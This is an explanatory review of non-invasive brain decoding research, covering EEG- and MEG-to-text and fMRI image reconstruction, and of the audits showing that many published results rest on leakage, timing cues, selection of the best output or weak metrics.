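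The decoder for a second dataset failed a simpler check. It was 73% accurate while people imagined the phrases and 71% accurate in the half-second after they stopped. It was evidently picking up slow changes in the recording that coincided with the order of the trials.

### Scoring the meaning

Researchers who think EEG-to-text has a future often blame the evaluation measures. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) acknowledges that higher BLEU scores need not mean better communication, and calls for more study of how EEG and language relate. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can get much of its BLEU score from common words and stock phrases. BLEU would also give a low score to a decoder that recovered the gist of a sentence in different words.

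They propose measuring retrieval accuracy instead. A separate language model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The decoder's output counts as correct if its embedding is closer to that of the true sentence than to those of several other sentences picked at random.

This measures something closer to meaning, but it doesn't protect against teacher forcing. Wang and colleagues report that, with teacher forcing, Wang and Ji's model picked the right sentence from two candidates 95.66% of the time and from 24 candidates 68.48% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 4.2%. This is the same model that Jo and colleagues found to do as well on noise as on EEG.

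Even without forcing, a decoder could do well by recognizing only the type of text. Suppose half the sentences are film reviews and half are from Wikipedia, and the decoder detects only which type a sentence is. With two candidates, the wrong one is of the other type half the time, and the decoder rules it out. The rest of the time it picks at random, so its overall accuracy is 75%. With 24 candidates, its accuracy would be 8.3%, double the rate for picking at random.

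This could easily happen with ZuCo. The film reviews belong to a separate reading task, so any difference between the recordings of the two tasks would reveal the type of text. Wang and colleagues' own system, SEMKEY, explicitly predicts the type and uses it to guide the sentence. It also receives a label for the dataset, and since all the film reviews are in ZuCo 1.0, any sentence labelled "ZuCo 2.0" must come from Wikipedia.

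Wang and colleagues report that SEMKEY beats GLIM at retrieval for every number of candidates, and that it produces disordered words when given noise. Disordered words are better than fluent invention, because a user would at least see that something was wrong. But failing on noise is weak evidence of decoding. A stronger test would swap in the same reader's EEG for another sentence of the same type and length, and draw the incorrect candidates from that type too.

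*Brain-CLIPLM* takes the more modest approach of extracting a few keywords from the EEG and having a language model build a sentence around them, within a fixed pool of ZuCo sentences. Keywords from the EEG led to better sentences than random keywords did, but worse ones than the true keywords. This is plausible evidence of a weak signal, but here too, the decoder might beat random keywords just by recognizing the type of text.

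### A benchmark with repeated sentences

In a paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhang and colleagues give the most direct answer to the sceptics. They accept that models do no better on ZuCo than on noise, but attribute this to the dataset. EEG changes from day to day even when a person thinks of the same sentence. Nobody in ZuCo reads the same sentence over several sessions, so a decoder cannot learn which part of the signal stays constant.

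The new COFETT dataset contains recordings from two participants, chosen from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test. Over eight days, the participants read short Chinese sentences word by word and then silently recalled them. On the last four days, each participant went through the same 252 sentences 16 times.

Zhang and colleagues also had the decoder output an embedding instead of text, and scored it by its correlation with the embedding of the true sentence. The best of their eight models scored 0.17 on EEG and 0.07 on noise. The other seven also scored higher on EEG than on noise. They conclude that EEG contains decodable information about language and that EEG-to-text is feasible.

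Their own results suggest a narrower conclusion. The test recordings came from different sessions than the training recordings, but the sentences were the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, the best model's score fell to 0.070, compared with 0.065 for noise. The decoder may have learned to recognize sentences from its training data, which Yang and colleagues would class as identifying a candidate rather than transcribing a message. When the models generated text without teacher forcing, the best one did little better on EEG than on noise even with repeated sentences, with BLEU-1 scores of 16.23% and 16.04%.

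The noise comparison needs checking. Each of the eight models has the same noise score on COFETT as on ZuCo to two decimal places, although the datasets are in different languages. It seems unlikely that anyone measured them separately. Every model's BLEU-1 score from the test without repetitions also matches its ZuCo score to within 0.02 percentage points. The gap between 0.17 and 0.07 is provisional until someone explains these coincidences or reruns the tests.

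A separate analysis, which used no decoder, indicates how weak any language signal is. Zhang and colleagues measured how much two recordings of the same person had in common, and found that the time of recording mattered several times more than the sentence. Recordings made on different days scored 18.3% if the sentence was the same and 17.7% if it was different, while recordings made close together in time scored about 21.5% whatever the sentence.

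The paper estimates that a correlation of 0.85, comparable to machine translation, would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence. At the experiment's pace, repeating 252 sentences that many times would take 175 days of recording per person. The paper notes that the estimate assumes steady improvement with more data and ignores EEG drift over longer periods.

### Telling two imagined words apart

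Even if decoding whole sentences is too ambitious, EEG might still distinguish a few words that a person says internally. To check the published evidence for this, Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Speech Imagery or Just Noise?*, set out to reproduce four methods on each of two widely used datasets. Every paper left out some detail of its method, and one gave too little information for them to try.

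Most of the other results came out lower than published. Tates's thesis, *Researching The Viability of Speech Imagery as a BCI Paradigm*, reports average shortfalls of 22.4 percentage points on one dataset and 14.2 on the other. In the worst case, a published accuracy of 88.6% on a two-way choice fell to 49.5%. How Tates and colleagues filled in the missing details could explain some of this, but they tried other plausible settings and found no significant improvement. They think leakage and poor evaluation are more likely causes.

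They then applied one standard method to four datasets of imagined speech and, for comparison, four of imagined hand movement, which is an established way to control a computer by EEG. For each participant, they tried 112 combinations of frequency band and time window and kept the best. On average, 36.1% of participants in the speech datasets had a statistically significant result, compared with 91.2% in the hand-movement datasets.

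The 36.1% is probably too high. At the thesis's threshold, a classifier that only guesses has about a 0.5% chance of passing in any one setting, and would have a 43% chance of passing at least once across 112 independent settings. The settings overlap, so the real figure is lower, but some of the successes are probably luck. The thesis also reports 13 successful participants, only 24% of the 55 people in the four speech datasets.

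The comparison between the two tasks is more reliable, because both had the same 112 chances. For hand movement, the best settings clustered at low frequencies, where earlier research had found the signal. For speech, they were scattered, and no setting gave significant results across the participants of any dataset. Tates and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated how close decoding imagined speech from EEG is to practical use, but not that it is impossible.

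Training on some people and testing on others gives no better results. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested this on three public datasets with controls against leakage. Decoding exceeded chance for at most two of 15 participants, and no result held up for a group as a whole.

A failure to find a signal means little unless the test could have found one. *How large an effect would we have seen?* checked this by adding an artificial signal to real recordings of people imagining one of four words. The signal was a dip in the 8–30 Hz rhythms that differed from word to word. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the decoder reliably detected a dip of 0.54 microvolts but missed one of 0.27. This decoder would therefore probably have detected a real difference of about half a microvolt if everyone shared it, but it could have missed a smaller difference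 or one that varied from person to person.

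## Words decoded from MEG, tested with synthetic signals

Decoding single words is less ambitious than decoding whole sentences, and MEG records the brain's response to words more clearly than EEG does. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) trained the same decoder design on nine EEG and MEG datasets, in which 723 people read or listened to English, Dutch or French. The decoder had to identify each word, given the recording and the word's start time.

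Other groups soon built on the design. This is the overlapping-window method that Jayalath and Parker Jones audited with synthetic signals in September 2026.

### Choosing the nearest word

For each word, software extracts a three-second window of the recording, starting when the word begins. A small network summarizes each window separately. A transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, then takes the summaries of all windows in a sentence and produces 1,024 numbers for each word.

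Training brings those numbers close to the embedding that the language model T5 gives to the word the person heard or read. At test time, the decoder picks the word whose embedding is closest to its own output:

chosen word = the w in the vocabulary that maximizes cos(ẑᵢ, e_w)

Here ẑᵢ is the decoder's output for the i-th word, e_w is the embedding of a candidate word w, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

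With a vocabulary of 250 words, the correct one was among the decoder's top ten up to 37% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. This is a balanced accuracy, which averages the results for each word so that "the" counts no more than a rarer word. Adding the transformer raised accuracy by about 50% on average over a network that handled each window alone. d'Ascoli and colleagues attributed the gain to the transformer's use of the surrounding context. They noted that it had never been trained on text, so it could not bring in prior knowledge of language. However, it could still have used a cue in the way they had cut up the recording.

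### How overlapping windows reveal word length

People say several words in three seconds, so the windows of neighbouring words contain many of the same samples. If word i + 1 begins d samples after word i, then throughout the overlap

xᵢ[n + d] = xᵢ₊₁[n]

where xᵢ[n] is the n-th sample in the window for word i. Suppose each window had only five samples from one sensor:

- first word: 4, 1, 7, 3, 9
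- second word: 7, 3, 9, 2, 6

The last three numbers of the first window are the first three of the second, so the second word began two samples later. A program can find this by sliding one window along the other and adding up the squared differences. The total is 27 with no shift, 137 with a shift of one and zero with a shift of two. The method would work just as well if the numbers came from dice. (In practice, preprocessing moves each window up or down a little, but the shapes still match.)

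The gap between two word onsets is a good guide to how long the first word lasted. In the data that Jayalath and Parker Jones used, the two had a correlation of 0.90. Duration narrows down the word, since one that lasted a tenth of a second could be "the" but is unlikely to be "something". Neighbouring windows in this data shared 90.6% of their samples on average, but a network that receives one window at a time can't compare them to calculate the gap.

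### Five versions of the input

The audit used LibriBrain100, a collection of MEG recordings of people listening to speech. Its main participant, subject 0, listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and unconnected sentences. Jayalath and Parker Jones kept the test speech and the test sessions out of training. They scored how often the decoder's first choice was correct among the 50 most frequent words, again as a balanced accuracy, so guessing would give 2%. They trained a separate decoder for each of five conditions:

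| Input | How the network received it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | All the windows of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal, continuous through the sentence | All the windows together | 22.0% |
| Only the time to the next word | All the intervals together | 22.9% |
| Real MEG | Each window alone | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal, a new one for each word | All the windows together, with no shared samples | 5.8% |

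The synthetic signal was a series of smooth random bumps, about three per second, unrelated to the speech. In the second condition, the experimenters cut it into windows at the true word onsets, so the windows overlapped exactly as the real MEG windows did.

Using one number per word therefore worked slightly better than using the full recording from 306 sensors. The network that handled each window alone reached 9.5%, so the recording did contain information about the words. But the joint network gained almost nothing from that information, probably because timing was much easier to learn.

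The last row is above 2% probably because the network still had information about the number of words in the sentence and the position of each one. The network in the fourth row had neither, so the fair comparison for its 9.5% is 2%, not 5.8%.

Further tests support the same explanation. The joint decoder was much more accurate on words whose length varied little, and its guesses tended to match the length of the particular utterance. When Jayalath and Parker Jones rebuilt natural sentences from separate recordings of the same words, so that no windows overlapped, the original decoder's accuracy collapsed. Retraining it on such sentences restored some of the accuracy, but it still did no better than decoding each word alone.

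They also took the decoders trained on subject 0 and tested them on the other 32 people in LibriBrain100, then trained new decoders on two more datasets, one of three people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories and one of French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The synthetic signal did about as well as real MEG each time.

The original results fit this explanation too. Two of the nine datasets come from reading experiments that gave every word the same amount of time, which made timing useless. According to Jayalath and Parker Jones, these are the only two in which decoding the words together did not help.

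One of the two datasets consists of MEG recordings of people reading *The Little Prince*. Top-ten accuracy ranged from 19% to 38% across participants, compared with 4% for guessing. Word timing can't explain these results, so they are still evidence of decoding. However, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that long words tended to be decoded as other long words, and words with accents or hyphens as other such words. The decoder was evidently using the brain's response to a word's appearance as well as its meaning.

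### Decoding each word alone

The fix is to stop the network from comparing windows. Cutting each window off at the end of its word wouldn't help, because the window's length would then give the network the same information. Jayalath and Parker Jones's version, SimpleB2T, keeps the embeddings and the training method but processes each window separately, with about 20 million parameters instead of 200 million. It then averages the outputs from several recordings of the same word and uses a language model to help choose the sentence.

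They tested it on sentences that a patient might need, such as "Can you wash my hands?" Subject 0 never heard these sentences. For each position, the experimenters took up to five held-out recordings of him or her hearing that word elsewhere, and strung them together. The decoder knew when each word began and how many words the sentence had, and it chose from a vocabulary of 92 words. It ranked sentences by

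score = Σ Aᵢ(wᵢ) + λ log p(sentence | prompt)

where Aᵢ(wᵢ) measures how well the recordings for position i fit the word wᵢ. As in the speech implants, λ sets the weight of the language model. The prompt told the model that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. These are the word error rates on the main set of 100 sentences:

| Method | One recording per word | Five recordings per word |
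|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Joint decoder with language model | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| SimpleB2T | 65.6% | 36.6% |

With one recording per word, the brain signal lowered the language model's error rate by about 8 percentage points, and only 6.4% of sentences were entirely correct. That share rose to 26% with five recordings per word. To provide five recordings, a person using such a system to communicate would presumably have to produce each word five times.

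Jayalath and Parker Jones also ran two signal-blind controls with five recordings per word. Noise gave an error rate of 97.1%, and real brain responses assigned to the wrong words gave 88.3%. Both are worse than the 73.8% from the language model alone, because the misleading neural scores pulled the model away from sensible sentences. Using 97.1% as the baseline would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the brain signal.

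The language model contributed a great deal because its prompt described the setting. When the prompt was only "Sentence:", the error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. The vocabulary is also tiny compared with that of ordinary English. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that accounts for this by multiplying the information a decoder conveys about each word by the share of everyday speech its vocabulary covers. By that measure, SimpleB2T conveyed 1.4% of the information in everyday English with one recording per word and 6.4% with five.

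Jayalath and Parker Jones compare their result with a 2021 implant that reached a median word error rate of 25.6% with a 50-word vocabulary. But the person with the implant was paralyzed and attempting to speak, while subject 0 was listening.

### Why the language model became more useful

With five recordings per word, decoding got 74.3% of words wrong using the brain signal alone, 73.8% using the language model alone, and 36.6% using both. The combination did better because the two failed on different words. The language model was strong on function words, such as "the" and "to", and the brain signal helped with verbs. After "Can you help me with my", for instance, a language model gives little basis for choosing "head" over "hand", so even weak evidence about the word's sound or meaning can decide between them.

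Word length adds little to a language model's predictions. It mostly separates short, common words from longer ones, and the model can often make that distinction from the sentence. Averaging five estimates of a word's length doesn't help either, because the average still gives only the length.

This is a plausible explanation for the disappointing results of earlier attempts to add language models to non-invasive decoders, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly. The benchmark's sentences are made of separate recordings, so the joint decoder had no timing cue to pass on. Jayalath and Parker Jones retrained that decoder on sentences without overlap to see whether the mismatch was the cause. With the language model and five recordings, its error rate was 79.2%, still higher than the language model's alone.

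In development, the best weight for the prior (λ) fell from 1.5 with one recording to 0.5 with three or more, as the neural evidence improved.

*Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) earlier combined word decoding with a language model. Mantegna and colleagues count its error rate among the first for non-invasive speech decoding to be significantly better than chance. Its method also built on the joint decoder, so the timing cue may have contributed to that result.

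### Sentence length as a cue

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), an audit of another kind of MEG decoder, had already found a related problem. It tested how well the decoder could rank the next piece of text in a sentence that a person had heard. Software padded all the recordings to the same length and marked where the real signal ended, which revealed how long each sentence was. The decoder ranked the right piece of text first 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with noise of the same duration.

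When Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings into three-second pieces instead, the scores fell to 5.10% for MEG and 1.53% for noise. Noise still scored well above the 0.05% expected from random ranking, so something besides brain activity was raising the scores, perhaps because some pieces of text are much more common than others.

Matching MEG to sound worked better. For each three-second window of MEG, the decoder had to pick out the audio the person was hearing from 1,464 clips kept out of training. It ranked the right clip first 44.4% of the time, compared with 0.08% when the trained decoder was given noise. Failing on noise is weak evidence on its own, as explained earlier, but here the decoder judged each window separately and all windows were the same length, so it could not use either length cue.

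Pooling the evidence from all the windows in a sentence made sentence length a factor again. Pooling raised accuracy to 52.1% with a correction for the number of clips in each sentence, and to 71.2% without it. The paper treats the higher figure as inflated because long sentences gained support just by having more clips.

Matching works only if the true audio is among the candidates, so it can't transcribe a message. It also seems to depend heavily on the sound of speech, which a person doesn't hear when composing a message silently. *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026) replaced parts of the recording to find out what a decoder of this type was using. The useful parts reflected whether anyone was speaking, how loud the speech was, rapid changes in the sound, and its phonetic content.

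### What a control has to preserve

Noise exposed the sentence-length cue because Zhang and colleagues gave it the same duration as the recording it replaced. The synthetic signal exposed the word-length cue because it ran continuously through the sentence and the experimenters cut it at the real word onsets. A signal-blind control has to preserve every non-neural cue in the real input, including the number and order of the words, their onset times, and any padding.

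The replacement signal must also make the cues easy enough for the network to find. Continuous white noise would have had the same overlap as the synthetic signal, but Jayalath and Parker Jones chose smooth bumps because white noise has few recognizable features for the network to match. The result has to be checked for each system, because in the same test on Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typing, timing explained little of the score.

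### Later scores

The joint design is still used as a baseline. The 2026 PNPL competition, whose organizers include Jayalath and Parker Jones, uses it as the reference model for decoding subject 0. *HDND* (2026), a later word-retrieval method, scored higher than a version of the joint design in all nine conditions tested. Beating this baseline doesn't show that a method uses brain activity better if the method can also infer when each word began. The competition keeps its test labels secret, but that doesn't remove this timing cue.

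Yang and Duan (2026) found in *MEG2text* that errors in evaluation can also make a decoder look worse than it is. They examined the public code for MEG-XL, another word decoder for LibriBrain100. During testing, the code left on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. It also failed to train or save two numbers used in the training objective. Correcting both errors raised top-ten accuracy on subject 0 from 53.04% to 60.21%. Guessing would give 20%, since there were 50 candidate words.

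Yang and Duan then replaced the nearest-embedding rule with a classifier trained on the same features, and accuracy rose to 63.98%. The old rule had almost never put six common words, including "the", "of" and "she", in the top ten, even though its scores for some of them carried information. The classifier recovered most of the six but left first-choice accuracy essentially unchanged. Adding a language model raised the 63.98% to 64.12%, which is probably a little high because Yang and Duan chose the final system from 20 variants by its test score.

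These corrections don't fix the timing problem. The network still processes up to 50 overlapping windows together, and Yang and Duan acknowledge that this exposes timing cues. Training the same system on a synthetic signal cut at the same onsets would show how much of the 64.12% depends on the brain recording.

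## Images reconstructed from fMRI scans

fMRI is too slow to follow individual words closely, but this matters less when a person is looking at a still picture. Several research groups use fMRI scans to reconstruct what someone was looking at, and the best results look like photographs. The ground truth is the image on the screen. But modern image generators can produce a photograph of almost anything, so a realistic result may owe little to the scan.

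### From a scan to a picture

Most of these systems learn from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in a scanner over about a year. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection with several written captions for each image.

Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto made the approach famous in December 2022, when they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to reconstruct images from NSD scans. According to Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, they used data from four of the eight participants and trained a separate model for each.

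Suppose a person in the scanner is looking at a photograph of an airplane in a blue sky. Linear regression first turns the scan into two sets of numbers. One describes the photograph's layout and colours in the compressed code that Stable Diffusion uses for images. The other estimates the embedding of the photograph's caption in CLIP, a model that gives similar numbers to a picture and to text describing it. Training uses scans paired with captioned photographs, but at test time the regression receives only the scan.

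The layout numbers produce a rough initial image. The diffusion model adds noise to that image and then removes it step by step, guided by the caption numbers. This last stage supplies most of the fine detail. If the caption numbers correspond to something like "airplane in the sky", the model adds windows and engines based on what it learned from billions of captioned pictures, whether or not the scan contained any trace of them.

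Later systems changed how the scan guides the generator. Brain-Diffuser (2023) also estimates CLIP's embedding of the picture itself. MindEye2 (2024) trains on other people's scans before adapting to a new person, and Brain-IT (2026) trains on all the participants together. *Seeing Through the Brain* (2025) turns the scan into a structured description of objects and their relations, which a diffusion model then illustrates. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) uses a single compact image feature instead, so that the system can work for people whose scans it was not trained on. In all of these systems, a generator still fills in whatever the scan doesn't determine.

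### An audit of two systems

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version 2025) tested Takagi and Nishimoto's system and Brain-Diffuser, and compared them with iCNN, an older method that adjusts an image until its features in an image-recognition network match those decoded from the scan. Co-author Yukiyasu Kamitani helped develop iCNN, so the team had a stake in the result.

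On the NSD's own test images, Brain-Diffuser got most of the layout and subject matter right, and Takagi and Nishimoto's system usually got the subject. Shirakawa and colleagues then retrained both systems on Deeprecon, paying crowd workers to write the captions the systems need. Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs, and its test set consists of 50 photographs from other categories and 40 artificial shapes. Both systems' images still looked realistic but were mostly wrong, and the ones for plain geometric shapes looked nothing like the shapes. iCNN's images were less polished but resembled the originals on both datasets.

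The failure could be due to the new categories or to the smaller training set, since Deeprecon has far fewer training images than the nearly 9,000 per person in the NSD. Further tests within the NSD help separate the two explanations.

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption embeddings of the NSD photographs in two dimensions. The photographs fell into about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training ones. The researchers also found training photographs that closely matched individual test photographs in subject and composition. No test photograph was in the training set, but the effect is similar to that of the repeated sentences in ZuCo.

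They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data, for example all the skiing photographs, and decoded scans of people looking at photographs from that cluster. The predicted features tended to fall in other clusters. The decoder's accuracy at identifying the right cluster was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A control decoder trained on equally many photographs, with the cluster included, did far better, so the amount of data can't explain the failure. The regression was largely classifying scans into categories it had already seen.

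Another test measured how often the predicted CLIP features identified the test photograph among a set that also included all 8,859 training photographs. Accuracy was close to zero. This is a severe test, because a decoder that correctly recovered "skier, on the left, going downhill" could still choose a similar training photograph. But some of the features that iCNN uses identified the right photograph moderately often.

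Takagi and Nishimoto had also generated five pictures for each test image and shown the one most similar to it. Nobody could do this in real use, because it requires already knowing what the person saw. To test how much this selection affected the results, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test images, which should have destroyed any information about what the person saw. Picking the best of five still produced some convincing matches.

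A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. If a system draws one of 40 subjects at random each time, the chance that at least one of five pictures has the right subject is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or 12%. A test set of 1,000 images would yield about 120 apparent successes, more than enough to fill a figure. (Five pictures generated from one scan share the same decoded features, so the real odds would differ.)

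### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failure on new categories to a property of linear regression that they call output dimension collapse. When every feature is predicted from the same voxels, ridge regression and similar methods give

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where ŷ is the predicted list of features, y₁ to y_N are the true features of the N training images, and the scan affects only the weights m. Every prediction is therefore a mixture of training images.

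Suppose three features measure snow, grass and water, and all the training photographs show either ski slopes (1, 0, 0) or giraffes (0, 1, 0). Someone then looks at a boat, whose features are (0, 0, 1). No mixture of ski slopes and giraffes contains water, so the decoder might output (0.2, 0.7, 0), and the generator will draw a giraffe. Even if the brain responded clearly to the water, the decoder's value for water would still be 0.

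Real photographs vary within a category, so the limit is less absolute than in this example. But if the training features are tightly clustered, the predictions stay close to those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues simulated this with artificial brain data, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying the number of clusters. The decoder never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough training clusters it did as well on new ones as on familiar ones. The number needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a dataset doesn't have to cover every possible kind of picture.

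Too few training images can have the same effect even without clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that 1,200 images can span at most 1,200 dimensions, while image features often have many more. They split the decoder's squared error into two parts:

total error = error within the reachable space + distance from the true features to that space

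The second part depends only on the images, so a developer can calculate it before scanning anyone. On Deeprecon, it accounted for most of an ordinary linear decoder's error, which suggests the small training set contributed to the failures there. One remedy is to select a separate set of voxels for each feature, as iCNN does, so the features can vary more independently.

Collapse affects the step from scan to features. Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators separately by giving them the true features of the target image, as if the brain decoding had been perfect. The two diffusion systems produced pictures with the right subject that looked noticeably different from the originals, while iCNN came close to reproducing them. In Brain-Diffuser, the layout features preserved the image well, but the stage guided by CLIP features changed it. Better scans alone would not make the diffusion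 systems produce an accurate picture.

### A decoder that only picks a category

A decoder tested on 1,000 photographs, 25 from each of 40 categories, might always identify the category but extract nothing else from the scan. For a photograph of a giraffe, it would pass the word "giraffe" to an image generator, which might draw a lifelike giraffe among trees. Beside the original, the picture would look like an impressive reconstruction. But choosing one of 40 categories takes only 5.3 bits of information, and the generator would have supplied the animal's pose, the trees and the light.

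The usual way to score such pictures is pairwise identification. Software compares the reconstruction with the true image and with another image from the test set, and counts a success if the true one is more similar. If the decoder can't distinguish images within a category but wins against other categories with probability q, Shirakawa and colleagues show that its accuracy with k equal categories is about

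accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With 40 categories and q = 1, the imaginary decoder scores 98.75%. The other image belongs to a different category 39 times out of 40, and the decoder is then always right. Even with q = 0.9, it would score 89%. But if it had to pick the exact photograph out of all 1,000, it could only guess among the 25 giraffes and would be right 4% of the time.

A decoder that fails to identify an image's category may still score above chance. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster of images from training, pairwise accuracy often stayed above 50% even though the decoder no longer recognized the cluster. Its prediction only had to be slightly closer to the true image than to the alternative, and a match in brightness or general setting may be enough.

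In *Phantom Evidence* (2026), Kamitani and Shirakawa evaluate tests of reconstructions using a likelihood ratio, which is how often a genuine reconstruction passes a test divided by how often a spurious one does. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so the ratio is 1.06 and realism is almost worthless as evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time but spurious ones only 1%, the ratio is 90.

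The 1% figure holds only if a spurious reconstruction does no better than chance. If the 100 candidates were drawn at random from the 40 categories, the category-only decoder would usually have two or three giraffe images to choose between and would be right about 37% of the time. The ratio would fall from 90 to about 2.4. Adding more candidates helps much less than drawing them all from the same category.

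### Newer systems and unfamiliar concepts

The audit covered two systems from 2022 and 2023. Kim, Park and colleagues ran a similar test on Brain-Diffuser, MindEye2 and Brain-IT in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026). They chose one of COCO's 12 broad object categories, such as animals, and removed every photograph containing it from one person's training data. They then tested the decoder on that person's scans for photographs that contained it.

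Besides the pairwise score, they used object-detection software to check whether the right object appeared in the reconstruction, so that a zebra had to come out as a zebra. These are averages over four people and all 12 types:

| Decoder | Pairwise score (CLIP): type in training | Type removed | Right object drawn: type in training | Type removed | Removed, synthetic scans added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
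| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

The results for Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 support the critics. When photographs of one type were removed from a person's training data, MindEye2 lost more than three quarters of its ability to draw the right object, although it had trained on other people's scans for that type. Its pairwise score still looked respectable. Removing the same number of unrelated photographs made almost no difference.

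The Brain-IT results are stronger evidence for the defenders. When a type of object was missing from a person's training data, Brain-IT still drew the right object 31.2% of the time, nearly two thirds of its rate with nothing removed. A decoder that could only sort scans into the categories in that person's training data should have done much worse. Some successes may still come from context, since a generator can add a surfboard to a scene with waves. Brain-IT had also been trained on other people's scans that included the missing type. Even with nothing removed, it drew the right object only about half the time.

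Kim and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a model to predict a person's brain activity from an image, starting from a vision network that already represents most everyday objects. They used it to make synthetic scans for photographs of the missing type and added these to the decoder's training data. This recovered between 37% and 87% of the lost performance, depending on the decoder and the measure.

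In one participant, correctly paired synthetic scans recovered 64% of the lost object detections, but the same photographs paired with the wrong synthetic scans recovered only 12%. The test scans were all real, so the improvement suggests that they contained information about the missing type that the decoder had not learned to use. Adding synthetic scans works only if the added photographs include the missing type, and real scans still give better results.

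### Pictures that exist only in the mind

An imagined picture has no independent record to compare with the output. Experimenters usually have people memorize some pictures, then show a word or letter as a cue and ask them to imagine the picture it stands for. They score the reconstruction against the memorized picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of this research, call the difference between that picture and the imagined one the proxy gap. For a standard distance measure d,

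|d(output, memorized) − d(output, imagined)| ≤ d(memorized, imagined)

If someone memorizes a photograph of a red car facing left but imagines it facing right, scoring against the photograph penalizes a perfect reconstruction of what they imagined and rewards a system that recognizes only "car" and happens to draw one facing left. Averaging more trials won't remove this error if the person always imagines the car the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, every imagined image that researchers have so far scored against a picture was a memorized one, not a scene that the person made up.

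Imagined pictures produce a weaker and spatially coarser brain signal than seen ones, as *NSD-Imagery* notes. That dataset pairs scans of NSD participants with six simple shapes, six complex scenes and six concept words. Kneeland, St-Yves and colleagues (2024) stated in the title of an early report that "fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery". Later results were more mixed, and *MIRAGE* (2025), which presents a system designed for imagined pictures, acknowledges that leading decoders often do poorly on them.

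Zhang and colleagues compiled the published scores from tests with 500 human raters. The raters had to tell the reconstruction of the target from one that the same system had made from a different brain pattern, so realism gave neither picture an advantage. Guessing would give 50%:

| System | All seen | All imagined | Simple shapes, seen | Simple shapes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 73.9% |
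| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.0% | 57.3% |

(The overall imagined scores include the concept words, which have no seen version.)

MIRAGE's scores are the strongest evidence for the defenders. The system scored well above chance on imagined bars and crosses, which are very unlike the photographs in the NSD. It uses simple linear regression to predict text and image features. The more complex MindEye2 did almost as well as MIRAGE on seen images but fell to chance on imagined shapes. Takagi and Nishimoto's overall scores did not differ from chance even for seen images.

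But there were only 12 pictures, and the swapped-in pattern could come from a different category, so recognizing the type of picture would often have been enough. All the scores also come from averages over repeated trials, so a user who imagined something only once would probably get a worse result.

### A disputed result on imagined photographs

In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported that they could reconstruct natural images that people had imagined. They used the Deeprecon recordings, in which three people imagined 25 memorized pictures, ten of them natural images. Their method added CLIP features and a sampling step they described as Bayesian to iCNN. In *FAQ (English)*, a page for the paper's readers, they give the method's pairwise accuracy on natural images as 75.3%, compared with 50.3% for iCNN.

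In November 2025, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues published a reanalysis using the released code, in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*. They found that the main figures showed pictures from only one of the three participants, and that the others' results, in the supplement, were visibly worse. That participant's omitted pictures were also poorer than the published ones. Repeated runs on the same brain data gave different images, and none consistently matched the quality of the published examples.

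The reanalysts' second objection is that Koide-Majima and colleagues measured similarity with the same features they used to make the images. The method adjusts an image until its features match the decoded ones. To show that this overlap can inflate the score, the reanalysts reconstructed the natural images from CLIP features alone. The results looked very different from the targets, yet pairwise accuracy was about 75% when measured with CLIP features and near chance when measured by comparing pixels.

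The original 75.3% may still be meaningful, since the original method also used other features. Scoring a method on its own features doesn't guarantee a high score either, since iCNN was scored that way and got 50.3%. But because each method was scored on different features, the difference between 75.3% and 50.3% can't show which one made more accurate pictures.

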